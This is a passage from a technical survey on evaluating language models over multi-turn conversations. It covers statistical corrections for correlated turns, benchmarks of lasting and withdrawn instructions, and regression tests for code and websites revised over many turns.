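| 0.9 | 9.1 | 110 | 3.8 points |

Published correlations cover this whole range. *GEMCo* (2026) reports 0.03 to 0.04 for labeled passages within counseling conversations. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has about 45 questions for each industrial maintenance rule and a correlation near 0.9. Accounting for that correlation widened its 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, which left three leading models statistically tied.

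An evaluator should measure the correlation between turns rather than assume a value. It is usually higher when they score the whole state, because one early error can make every later turn fail.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of $\rho$. For each conversation $c$, the evaluator adds up how far the scores of its turns lie above or below the overall average, and calls the total $D_c$. If $n$, the total number of turns, is large, the formula comes to

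$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

When the turns of a conversation go right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of canceling out, so the standard error grows.

Miller applied this correction to three ordinary benchmarks with related questions. The corrected standard error was 1.10 times the naive one for RACE-H, 1.88 times for MGSM and 3.05 times for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

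The evaluator can also resample whole conversations, a method called a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the score on all the turns in that sample.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this automatically. Resampling single turns would break up the conversations and bring back the narrow interval.

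These corrections are still rare. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no correction. It also tested for links between measurements of each turn and labels for manipulative replies in 202 conversations. Of the 81 links that looked significant when turns were treated as independent, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after correction. In a check on new conversations, 57% of the links that had stayed significant replicated, compared with 30% of those that hadn't, so some of the links lost to correction were probably real. The conversations came from only five users, so the 42% could be quite different in other data.

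With few conversations, even the corrected standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a related model with one shared effect per group. This model treats every pair of scores in a group as equally correlated, which is doubtful for conversations because scores on turns 1 and 2 may be more closely correlated than scores on turns 1 and 10.

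### Repeated runs and comparisons between models

Rerunning a script reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but not the uncertainty from having few scripts. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

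In a rolled-forward evaluation, each repeat has to start at turn 1, because sampling turn 10 five times from one saved history would miss the variation in the nine earlier replies. The evaluator should then average the runs of each script and treat each script as one group when estimating uncertainty, since running ten scripts ten times each does not give 100 independent results.

Results can still vary between runs when the model always chooses its most likely next token. Varshney and Yadav used this setting, and their results moved by a few points between runs because tiny numerical differences in the computation built up over the turns. Miller advises against changing the sampling settings just to reduce noise, since this also changes the model's behavior.

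Having a judge model grade the same reply again also adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

To compare two models on the same scripts, the evaluator should subtract their scores script by script and compute the standard error of the mean difference. If each model's score has a standard error of 2.4 points, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the difference. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across scripts, the paired calculation gives 2.4. Pairing may reduce the standard error less than in single-turn tests, because the two models' conversations diverge after the first reply.

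### Conversations that end early or lose their beginning

Some evaluations stop a conversation after a failure, and some simulated users leave before the end. The average score at a late turn then covers only the conversations that reached that turn.

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time in 50 easy conversations and 50% of the time in 50 hard ones, and each conversation stops at its first mistake. The average accuracy at turn 1 is 70%. By turn 5, about 33 easy conversations and 3 hard ones remain, so the average rises to 87% even though the model hasn't improved.

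In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, the simulated user often ended the conversation before the 15-turn limit, mainly because the support wasn't helping. The paper counts an early exit as a failure and plots the average scores together with the number of conversations that reached each turn. *One Battle After Another* (2025) similarly reports the share of conversations still running at each turn.

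*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) follows the same conversations through turns 1 to 5 and leaves out any shorter ones. The trend across turns therefore can't come from a changing mix of conversations, but it only applies to those that lasted at least five turns.

If some conversations stop for unrelated reasons, such as a software fault, the evaluator can estimate the share without a failure by turn $t$ with the Kaplan–Meier formula, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses for unsafe replies:

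$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of conversations still running at turn $i$ and $d_i$ the number that fail there. If 10 of 100 fail at turn 1, software faults then stop another 15, and 6 of the remaining 75 fail at turn 2, the estimate is $0.90 \times 0.92 \approx 0.83$. The formula assumes that the 15 would have gone on to fail as often as the rest. That is wrong if a user left because the replies were bad.

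When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software can cut its early turns, as in SEQUOR. The model may then fail only because the rule being tested is no longer in its context. The evaluator should record the first turn at which this happens and score later turns separately. Kruthof could rule out this cause because the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's window.

### What a report should state

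- Who wrote the assistant's turns, how the user's turns came about, and how many turns were void or repaired.
- Which items the state record tracks, and whether a score covers the latest change, the whole state or everything so far.
- The numbers of scripts, conversations, turns and runs per script. Miller recommends printing the number of groups next to the number of questions.
- A 95% interval that treats the conversation as the unit, or the script if there are several runs, along with the correlation within each group.
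- The number of conversations that reached each turn, and why the others stopped.
- The model version, the sampling settings, the largest share of the context window used, and any cuts to the history or to replies.
- The judge, its agreement with people, and the results with a second judge if the scores depend on one.
- Whether questions about the rules ran in separate copies of the conversation, and how often the model followed each rule at turn 1.

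If the evaluator also publishes the transcripts and state records, other researchers can rescore the conversations under a different rule without running the models again.

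## What tests of lasting and changing instructions have found

People often give a chat assistant an instruction once, such as "answer in French", and expect it to hold until they change it. Several benchmarks measure how well models keep following such instructions, and their results conflict on whether longer conversations make this harder.

An early example is Multi-IF, a three-turn benchmark that He, Jin and colleagues published in 2024. The user adds rules about format from turn to turn and never withdraws any. Varshney and Yadav ran its 909 English conversations with the model's own replies in the history. The small model Llama-3.1-8B passed 73.5% of first turns, 55.7% of second and 40.0% of third.

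A reply at the third turn has more rules to satisfy than one at the first, so the steep drop in pass rate may not be due to forgetting. If each turn added rules as hard as those of the first, and the model's chance of following each set were independent of the others, it would pass $0.735^2 \approx 54\%$ of second turns and $0.735^3 \approx 40\%$ of third turns without forgetting anything. To measure forgetting, an evaluator has to keep the number of rules constant as the conversation grows.

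### Fifty turns under the same rules

SEQUOR, the 50-turn benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, does this in two of its five regimes. The researchers had a language model extract rules from a million real chats and kept 1,446 rules. They kept a rule only if it suited most tasks, models usually broke it when not asked to follow it, and three judge models agreed on whether a reply followed it. Examples include ending every reply with "Thank you for asking" and never using the word "and". In each regime, 200 invented people ask 50 scripted questions about their day, and the model's own replies stay in the history.

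The table shows how far the share of replies that followed every active rule fell between turn 1 and turn 50, in percentage points. It gives the average over 11 models and the figure for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of them.

| Regime | What the user does | Average fall | Gemini's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one rule at the start | 26 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | Gives three rules at the start | 38 | 24.4 |
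| Replace | Swaps the rule for a new one every ten turns | 23 | 11.5 |
| Add | Gives one rule at the start and adds two more later | 63 | 40.0 |
| Everything | Adds and replaces rules at random | 27 | 9.0 |

The abstract gives smaller falls of more than 11% for one rule, more than 40% for several and more than 9% for the random mix. These are probably the best model's results rather than the average, although Gemini's fall with one rule is only 10.5 points in the detailed results. The 38% given in the introduction for three simultaneous rules is the average over all models.

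The size of the drop varied widely between models. With one rule, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points and Gemma3-4B lost 54.5. Larger models didn't always lose less, since GPT-oss-120B lost 35.5 points and Qwen3-4B only 12.5. The test included no frontier model.

Part of the 63-point fall in the Add regime comes from having three rules at the end instead of one. Tuples is a fairer comparison because it has three rules throughout. Average accuracy in the Add regime dropped below that in Tuples as soon as the third rule was added, so the models did worse when they received the rules one at a time. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble remembering the earlier rules or combining them with new ones. The history may also mislead the model, because it contains replies that were correct when only one rule applied.

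The judge's errors lower scores at every turn. In a check on answers written to follow or break a rule, it caught 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers that followed the rule. If such errors are independent, a model that followed three rules perfectly would score about 69% ($0.883^3$). These errors make the absolute scores in Tuples and Add too low, but a constant error rate can't explain a steady decline under the same rules.

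### What happens after a replacement

When the user replaces the rule, average accuracy returns to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on how many turns have passed since the user stated the rule than on the total length of the conversation.

Accuracy then often declines faster than it did after the first rule, possibly because the model imitates the many replies now in its history that were written under older rules. SEQUOR's results can't confirm this, because its judge checks only the active rules and doesn't record whether a reply still follows an old one.

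SEQUOR's questions don't build on earlier answers, because Canaverde and colleagues told the language model that wrote them to avoid this. The scripted turns therefore stay valid whatever the tested model replies. But the tested model only has to carry the rules forward, so SEQUOR can't show whether it revises its own drafts correctly.

The sliding window probably removed an early rule from only some of the conversations. Most of the models could take in 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the average conversation in the Single regime had 41,000. GPT-oss-120B's conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, with a spread of 50,000 either way, so some may well have lost the first turn. Gemini's conversations averaged 34,000 tokens, and it can take in over a million, so the sliding window can't explain its decline. In the Everything regime, the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns,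 and accuracy still fell by 27 points on average.

### A benchmark that finds no effect of length

*ComplexIF* tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations with four to ten user turns. It uses reference histories written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and scores only the last reply. In its main set of 1,245 tasks, programs check one to three format rules.

The number of turns made no detectable difference to the pass rate, which rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn with a standard error of 0.46. Models followed rules from the opening turn as often as rules from shortly before the final reply. Zhu and Yuan also found nearly constant pass rates between turns 3 and 12, though it isn't clear who wrote the conversation histories they used.

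The number of rules mattered much more. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Models followed each rule about as often in all three cases (33% to 40% of the time), so extra rules mainly gave them more chances to break one.

These rules are hard to follow even right after the user states them. One requires each sentence to start with the last word of the previous one. In a poem written under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and started the next with "Sea-light", which broke the rule.

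The two benchmarks may conflict less than they seem. The 95% interval for the effect of length in *ComplexIF* runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per turn, which is consistent with a loss of up to about 2 points between four and ten turns. If the falls in SEQUOR's Single regime were spread evenly over the conversation, the average model would lose 3.2 points over six turns and Gemini would lose 1.3. *ComplexIF* could easily have missed a decline as slow as Gemini's. Its result is evidence against a decline as fast as the average model's, but this comparison is rough because pass rates in *ComplexIF* are so much lower.

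The task selection may also hide some forgetting. The designers kept a task only if a strong model passed it in at least one of eight attempts at the final reply. If long conversations sometimes make models lose track of a rule, this filter would have removed some of the worst cases.

### What could explain the difference

| Possible explanation | SEQUOR | *ComplexIF* | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
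| Length | 50 turns | 4 to 10 turns | The decline may be too slow to see in ten turns |
| Whose replies | The model's own | Strong models' replies | A model's own lapses stay in the history, while good replies show it what to do |
| Type of rule | Style, language and simple format | Precise control of words and counts | A model that can't follow a rule at turn 1 has little to lose later |
| Models | Open models and one small Gemini model | Includes several frontier models | Stronger models may keep to a rule for longer |

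Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, which use the model's own replies, Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn but 65.3% at the eighth. The number of active rules also changed over these turns, but in *ComplexIF* the share of rules followed stayed roughly constant as the number of rules increased. The drop could come from the model's own replies, or a small model may forget sooner.

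An experiment could separate the explanations by varying one possible cause at a time. SEQUOR's questions suit this well because they still make sense if the evaluator replaces the model's earlier replies.

1. Use the same models and the same 50 questions throughout. Give some conversations a rule from SEQUOR and others a rule from *ComplexIF*, choosing rules that each model can usually follow at turn 1.
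2. Run every conversation with three histories: the model's own replies, another model's replies that follow the rule, and another model's replies that ignore it.
3. Score the replies at turns 1, 4, 10, 25 and 50.
4. At each of these turns, make a second copy of the conversation in which the user repeats the rule in the latest message.

If accuracy falls with all three histories, the length of the conversation or the distance from the rule is probably responsible. The copies with the repeated rule show which, because they remove the distance but not the length. If accuracy falls with the model's own replies and with replies that ignore the rule, but not with replies that follow it, the model is probably copying earlier lapses. This would resemble self-conditioning, in which a model's own mistakes make new ones more likely. A decline for only one type of rule, or only in the weaker models,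 would support the last two explanations.

The experiment would need about 1,400 conversations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall, assuming an accuracy of about 80% and a correlation of 0.5 between the early and late scores of the same conversation. SEQUOR has 200 conversations in each set, enough to detect its large falls but not a decline as small as the one *ComplexIF* might have missed.

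### How much the judge matters

Wherever possible, the evaluator should also use rules that a program can check. A second set of tasks in *ComplexIF* covers instructions about tone, persona and the like, most of which need a language model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each scored the same replies from all 14 models.

Changing the judge moved a model's pass rate by 5.0 to 8.7 points, with an average of 7.1. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient judge and GPT-5.5 almost always the strictest. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were only 1.8 points apart. The judges still ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

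The judges' verdicts on single instructions were less consistent. Pairs of judges agreed on 94% to 96% of them, but every judge passed most replies, so two judges would often have agreed by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was only moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.53 to 0.64). It is therefore safer to compare models scored by the same judge than to compare scores from two benchmarks that use different judges.

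### Conversations that end after repeated failures

Users also leave a topic and return to it later. EvolIF, the benchmark in *One Battle After Another*, includes this in 150 scripted conversations. At each turn, a program keeps the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one. It then adds, changes or removes rules for that topic, and a language model turns the result into a user message. The rules fall into 12 groups, such as length and capitalization, and a topic can have only one active rule from each group.

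A turn passes only if the reply follows every active rule. The conversation ends after three failures in a row, to represent a user running out of patience, and any success resets the count. The formula printed in the paper reverses these two cases. The table gives results for five of the ten models, all from 2025 and since surpassed.

| Model | Turns before the end | Turns passed | Longest run of passes | Share of turns passed |
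|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 69.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 61.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 59.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 49.7% |

The number of turns a conversation lasts is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many failures the user tolerates. When *One Battle After Another* ended conversations at the first failure instead of the third, GPT-5's total credit, which counts partly correct replies, fell from 17.1 turns to 7.0. The top three models stayed in the same order.

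The ending rule also makes other results hard to interpret. The paper reports that conversations ended at the highest rates around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, and attributes this to a shared limit on how much complexity the models can handle. But no conversation can end before its third turn, so the rule partly explains the peak at turns 4 to 5. Averages for later turns also cover only the conversations that had not yet ended.

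The recovery rate, the share of failures followed by a success, has a similar problem. Each conversation ends with three failures, so at least two failures per conversation are followed by another failure. GPT-5 failed about five turns per conversation, including the last turn, which has no turn after it. At most about half of its other failures could have been followed by a success. Its recovery rate of 29%, the highest of any model, is therefore less poor than it looks for a model that passed 73% of its turns.

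Results in EvolIF varied widely with the type of rule, which may also explain much of the difference between the results of SEQUOR and *ComplexIF*. On average, models avoided forbidden words in 89% of cases but used a keyword the exact number of times requested in 36%. GPT-5 got the exact count right 91% of the time and Grok-4-Fast 9%.

EvolIF can miss a model that keeps following a rule the user has dropped. If the user drops an "all capitals" rule without replacing it, the model can go on writing in capitals without losing credit. If the user instead changes the rule to "all lowercase", a model that still writes in capitals breaks the new rule and fails.

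### Requests that the user revises

A user can also revise the task itself. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) build conversations by working backwards from existing test questions. The original question is what the user wants at the end, and a language model invents earlier versions that the user then changes. For example, a user who ends up wanting a restaurant in Brooklyn might first ask for one in New York. The existing checker for the original question can score the final answer, so the researchers need no judge.

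They tested three kinds of change: revealing a detail late, revising a detail, and switching to a related task. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind occurred twice, either by itself or together with the other two.

| Task | One prompt | Details revealed late | Details revised | Task switched | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (200 questions) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
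| Database queries (100) | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Web-style search (100) | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair (50) | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Revised details did little harm. GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 4 points lower with revisions on three of the tasks, and it solved two more software problems with them than without. With so few questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. In the search questions, GPT-5.5 lost much more when details arrived late than when the task switched, although Tack and colleagues conclude that switching tasks is consistently the hardest change.

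Some of the most dramatic results are probably poor measures of how well models track requests. Three models, including GPT-5.1, dropped to zero on software repair when all six changes occurred. GPT-5.1 and others often used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn before they finished, mostly on searching through files.

Two further tests suggest why switches are difficult. In a math conversation, GPT-5.1 could state the user's current request in 96% of cases after two revisions, but in only 82% after two switches. In the database tasks with switches, repeating the user's whole current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%. Much of the loss therefore came from failing to work out the current request. Accuracy was still below the single-prompt score of 80%, but the difference is only five questions, too few to show that the older text still interfered.

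The study has no condition in which the user simply withdraws a request. A switch drops some old requirements but also gives the model a new task, so it doesn't test withdrawal on its own.

### Training models to drop withdrawn rules

Varshney and Yadav tested withdrawal directly and also tried to fix the problem through training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of listing the current rules and writing replies that follow them. The model then produced more training examples, and the researchers kept only those in which the list was exactly right and the reply followed every active rule and no old one.

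In conversations with familiar kinds of rules, the trained model correctly listed the active and withdrawn rules at 92% of turns. But it followed withdrawn rules 25.8% of the time, up from 11.0% before training. Practice at obeying rules apparently made it more likely to keep obeying them after the user withdrew them.

The researchers then added preference training, which teaches a model to favor one reply over another. In most of the 931 pairs of replies, the rejected reply followed an old rule and the preferred one didn't. The table shows results on 300 new conversations that included six kinds of rules absent from training. IFEval tests models on single prompts with formatting rules.

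| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Active rules followed | Old rules still followed | Conversations without any error | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| After training on examples | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 66.7% |
| After preference training | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Halfway between original and final | 88.5% | 15.2% | 41.3% | 70.6% |

The content of the pairs was essential. The rate for old rules hardly changed from 24.6% when the researchers swapped the labels on half of the pairs, and it rose to 28.4% when the pairs covered only active rules.

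The training made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. Besides the loss on IFEval, its score at the third turn of Multi-IF fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and final models recovered most of this loss and produced the most error-free conversations, but the averaged model followed old rules about as often as the original.

On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full training reduced the rate of following withdrawn rules from 23.0% to 14.4% and raised the share of error-free conversations from 16.3% to 35.7%. When the researchers repeated the Llama training with a different random seed, the share of error-free conversations rose again, but the improvement on withdrawn rules was small enough to be chance. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and Varshney and Yadav note that stronger models may already follow few withdrawn rules, which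 would leave less for such training to fix.

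## What tests of code and web pages revised over many turns have found

A user who asks for a program and then for another feature expects the model to extend the program it has already written without breaking it, whereas a model can often follow a formatting rule by writing a fresh reply. Programs are also easy to check, because the evaluator can run them on inputs with known results and repeat the same tests after every later turn with almost no extra effort.

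### A test set that grows with the program

Developers call this regression testing. In a multi-turn evaluation, the tests for each new feature join a regression set once the model's code passes them. Write $A_j$ for the tests of the feature requested at turn $j$, and $W_t$ for the tests of anything the user has withdrawn or replaced by turn $t$. The evaluator then reruns

$$R_t = \Big(\bigcup_{\substack{j<t\\ A_j\ \text{passed}}} A_j\Big) \setminus W_t.$$

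This set covers only features that once worked, so a failed test in it is a regression. Failures in features that never worked count as unfinished work.

Here is how a conversation about a function that adds up a list of prices might go.

| Turn | The user asks for | Tests added | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function | 4, 6 and 5 give 15; an empty list gives 0 | Writes it correctly |
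| 2 | A check that rejects invalid input | "soup" gives an error | Adds a check that also rejects an empty list |
| 3 | Support for numbers written as text | "4" and 6 give 10 | Adds the conversion but leaves the faulty check |
| 4 | Caching, so that repeated requests run faster | A repeated request uses the stored result | Rewrites the function around the cache and drops the conversion |

The model does what the user asks at every turn, but by turn 4 the program has two regressions. The tests from turn 1 catch the first, because an empty list no longer gives 0. Only the test added at turn 3 catches the second, because none of the turn 1 tests includes a number written as text.

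### Eight requests about one function

Ma and colleagues sent these four kinds of request, followed by four more, for each of 542 short Python tasks. At turn 5 the user asks for new functionality, at turn 6 for the code to be repackaged as a class, at turn 7 for logging and usage statistics, and at turn 8 for a faster algorithm. The model's own replies stay in the history. From turn 6 on, a program adapts the tests to the class, so that the repackaging itself doesn't count as a failure.

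Their regression set doesn't grow. It consists of the original tests for each task, and the table shows the percentage that still passed.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
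| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 31.6 |

Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks ended with a lower score than they had at turn 1. All six models are much weaker than current ones, so the pattern of decline is more informative than the rates.

Most of the decline came from a few kinds of request. GPT-4o lost 14.3 points over turns 2 and 3, then only 1.1 over the next four turns, so the length of the conversation seems to matter less than what the user asks for. Two models' scores suggest a sustained recovery, although the paper concludes that no model shows one. Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5% at turn 3 to 66.5% at turn 6, and DS-R1-Distill-32B rose from 24.7% to 56.8%. DS-R1-Distill-32B's programs had also grown from 47 lines to 175 at turn 3, so some of its apparent regressions may have been rambling or unfinished replies.

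Four of the researchers classified 384 failures, of which 336 came after turn 1. In 110 of these (33%), the model had added a check that rejected valid input, as in the empty-list example. In another 102, new logic contradicted the old. The model had dropped an earlier requirement or some of its details in only 81 (24%). The fixed wording of the requests may have caused some of the overly strict checks. For example, "Accept numbers written as text" makes little sense for a function that reverses text, and a model that turned "012" into a number before reversing it would get the wrong answer.

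Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models. The first adds a recap of all earlier requests to the start of each new message. The second, which they call a verification gate, reruns the tests after each turn. If the score has dropped, the model gets its last passing version back and one more try. The program keeps the retry if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected version. The table shows how many points each model lost between turns 1 and 8.

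| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 44.5 |
| Recap | 11.1 | 40.3 |
| Gate | 3.2 | 28.8 |
| Both | 3.5 | 33.8 |

The recap had little effect on DeepSeek-V3's score. The run with the recap finished 4.3 points ahead of the run without it, but it was already 3.6 points ahead at turn 1, before any recap, because the model's answers vary between runs. The small effect fits the finding that most failures weren't due to forgetting.

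The gate worked much better, but the paper used the same tests to choose which version to keep and to measure the result, so some of the gain comes from picking the better of two attempts. The gate also can't protect a feature that the original tests don't cover. The paper illustrates the gate with a caching change that breaks the conversion of text to numbers, which the gate would catch only if an original test used text that needed converting.

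### Code that passes its tests but is harder to extend

A program can pass every test and still have a design that makes it hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 36 problems. Each has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in all, and each checkpoint adds requirements. At each checkpoint, an agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run commands, has to extend its own earlier program. Only the files carry over, so the agent sees its earlier code but not the conversation that produced it.

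One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to handle Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent can pass all the tests at the first checkpoint whether it spreads Python-specific rules throughout the program or keeps them in a separate part. But if it spreads them throughout, it will have to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

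Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates for 15 models. The strict rate requires a program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate uses only tests of behavior that the current requirements state or show. No model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), compared with 55 (28.1%) in isolation and 131 (66.8%) on the core tests.

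At 26 checkpoints, GPT-5.5's program passed all the new tests but failed at least one old test. These failures aren't necessarily regressions, because the benchmark carries old tests forward even if the agent never passed them.

The benchmark also measures two properties of the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, $\text{CC}$, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every added condition or loop. Each function $f$ gets a mass that also depends on its number of lines, $\text{SLOC}$:

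$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)}.$$

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is $200/240 \approx 0.83$. Splitting the large function into functions with a complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero.

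Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Over the course of a problem, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 added nearly identical branches to the same function for each new option, and the function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 public Python projects, sampling up to 30 past versions of each.

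| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Projects or runs with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers based many of the 137 patterns on code that agents had written, so agents are likely to score worse. The steps also differ, since an agent's step is a batch of new requirements for a young program, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled versions, often of a mature program. The higher erosion of the agents' code is more convincing than the difference in speed, because the erosion formula doesn't depend on those patterns.

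A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan made the code cleaner from the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the models tested. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits ended a problem with better code than it started with.

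The cleaner programs didn't pass more tests either. GPT-5.5's strict solve rate dropped from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list of bad habits and to 8.2% with the plan. If erosion were a major cause of later failures, halving it should have helped. Perhaps eight checkpoints are too few for a messy design to cause much trouble, or the two measures miss the design choices that matter most. The study shows that agents' code gets messier, but it doesn't show that this causes their failures.

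### Damage to existing websites

*ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression set that grows during each task. In 320 tasks the model changes an existing website, and in 80 it builds one from scratch. A simulated user reveals the work in stages fixed in advance. When the model completes a stage, that stage's checks join the regression set, and a program reruns the whole set at every later checkpoint. The checks cover pages in particular states, such as a shopping cart after the user has added an item.

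The designers kept a task only if their own solution passed every protected check through the final turn. This rules out requests that contradict earlier ones, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model removes a feature the user no longer wants.

Only 198 of 8,737 runs by 13 models completed a task without breaking a protected check. The main regression figures cover 674 runs in which the model did all the requested work on an existing site. In 73 of these (10.8%), the model broke something it had got working earlier in the run. In 38 of the 73, the finished site still passed the general checks for problems such as blank routes and browser errors, so those checks alone would not have revealed the damage.

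GPT-5.5 passed the largest share of checks overall but also had the highest rate of such regressions, at 20.7%. A model that completes more stages has more working results that can later break, and they are rechecked more often, so the high rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is unusually prone to breaking them.

Wu and colleagues also ran the checks on the websites before the model changed them, to find anything it broke. They had results from before and after the changes for 586 completed runs.

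| What the model broke | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something that worked in the original site | 66 | 11.3% |
| Something the model had got working itself | 57 | 9.7% |
| Both | 16 | 2.7% |
| At least one of the two | 107 | 18.3% |

The figure for the original sites is less reliable. All 66 cases depend on two checks, one for pages that scroll sideways and one for errors in the browser's log. When the researchers retested 13 of the untouched sites on a rebuilt machine, only 85% of the results matched, and these two checks were among the main sources of disagreement. Some of the 66 cases may therefore be due to differences between machines rather than the model's changes.

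In a smaller experiment, cutting the history to the last five turns lowered the share of checks passed by 9.4 points. The model completed almost as many stages, but did them less well. It still received source files from the current site but lost the older conversation, including the user's requests, test reports and its own replies. The result suggests that something in that conversation was useful, but the experiment doesn't show which part.

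The effect on regressions is unclear. The number of runs that broke a protected check rose from zero to two out of 14, which could easily be chance. Telling the model to leave unrelated behavior unchanged raised the share of checks passed by 7.8 percentage points. With that instruction, the number of runs with such regressions fell from 12 to 7 out of 99, which could also be chance.

### Are later requests harder anyway?

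*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates by turn for eight models, which each created 150 small web applications and revised them four times. One model tried out each version in a browser, and a judge model then scored it. The average pass rate was about the same at turns 1 and 2, then fell to 39.4% at turn 3 and 35.1% at turn 4. For applications that had to read and change outside data, the rate fell from 39.5% at turn 2 to 14.0% at turn 4. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, passed 74.9% of turns but passed all five turns in only 37.3% of tasks.

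Several things could cause this decline. As in Multi-IF, the number of requirements grows from turn to turn. The later requests may also be harder in themselves. And if a version doesn't run, the benchmark skips the remaining turns and counts them as failures. It skipped 690 of the 6,000 planned turns, all after turn 1.

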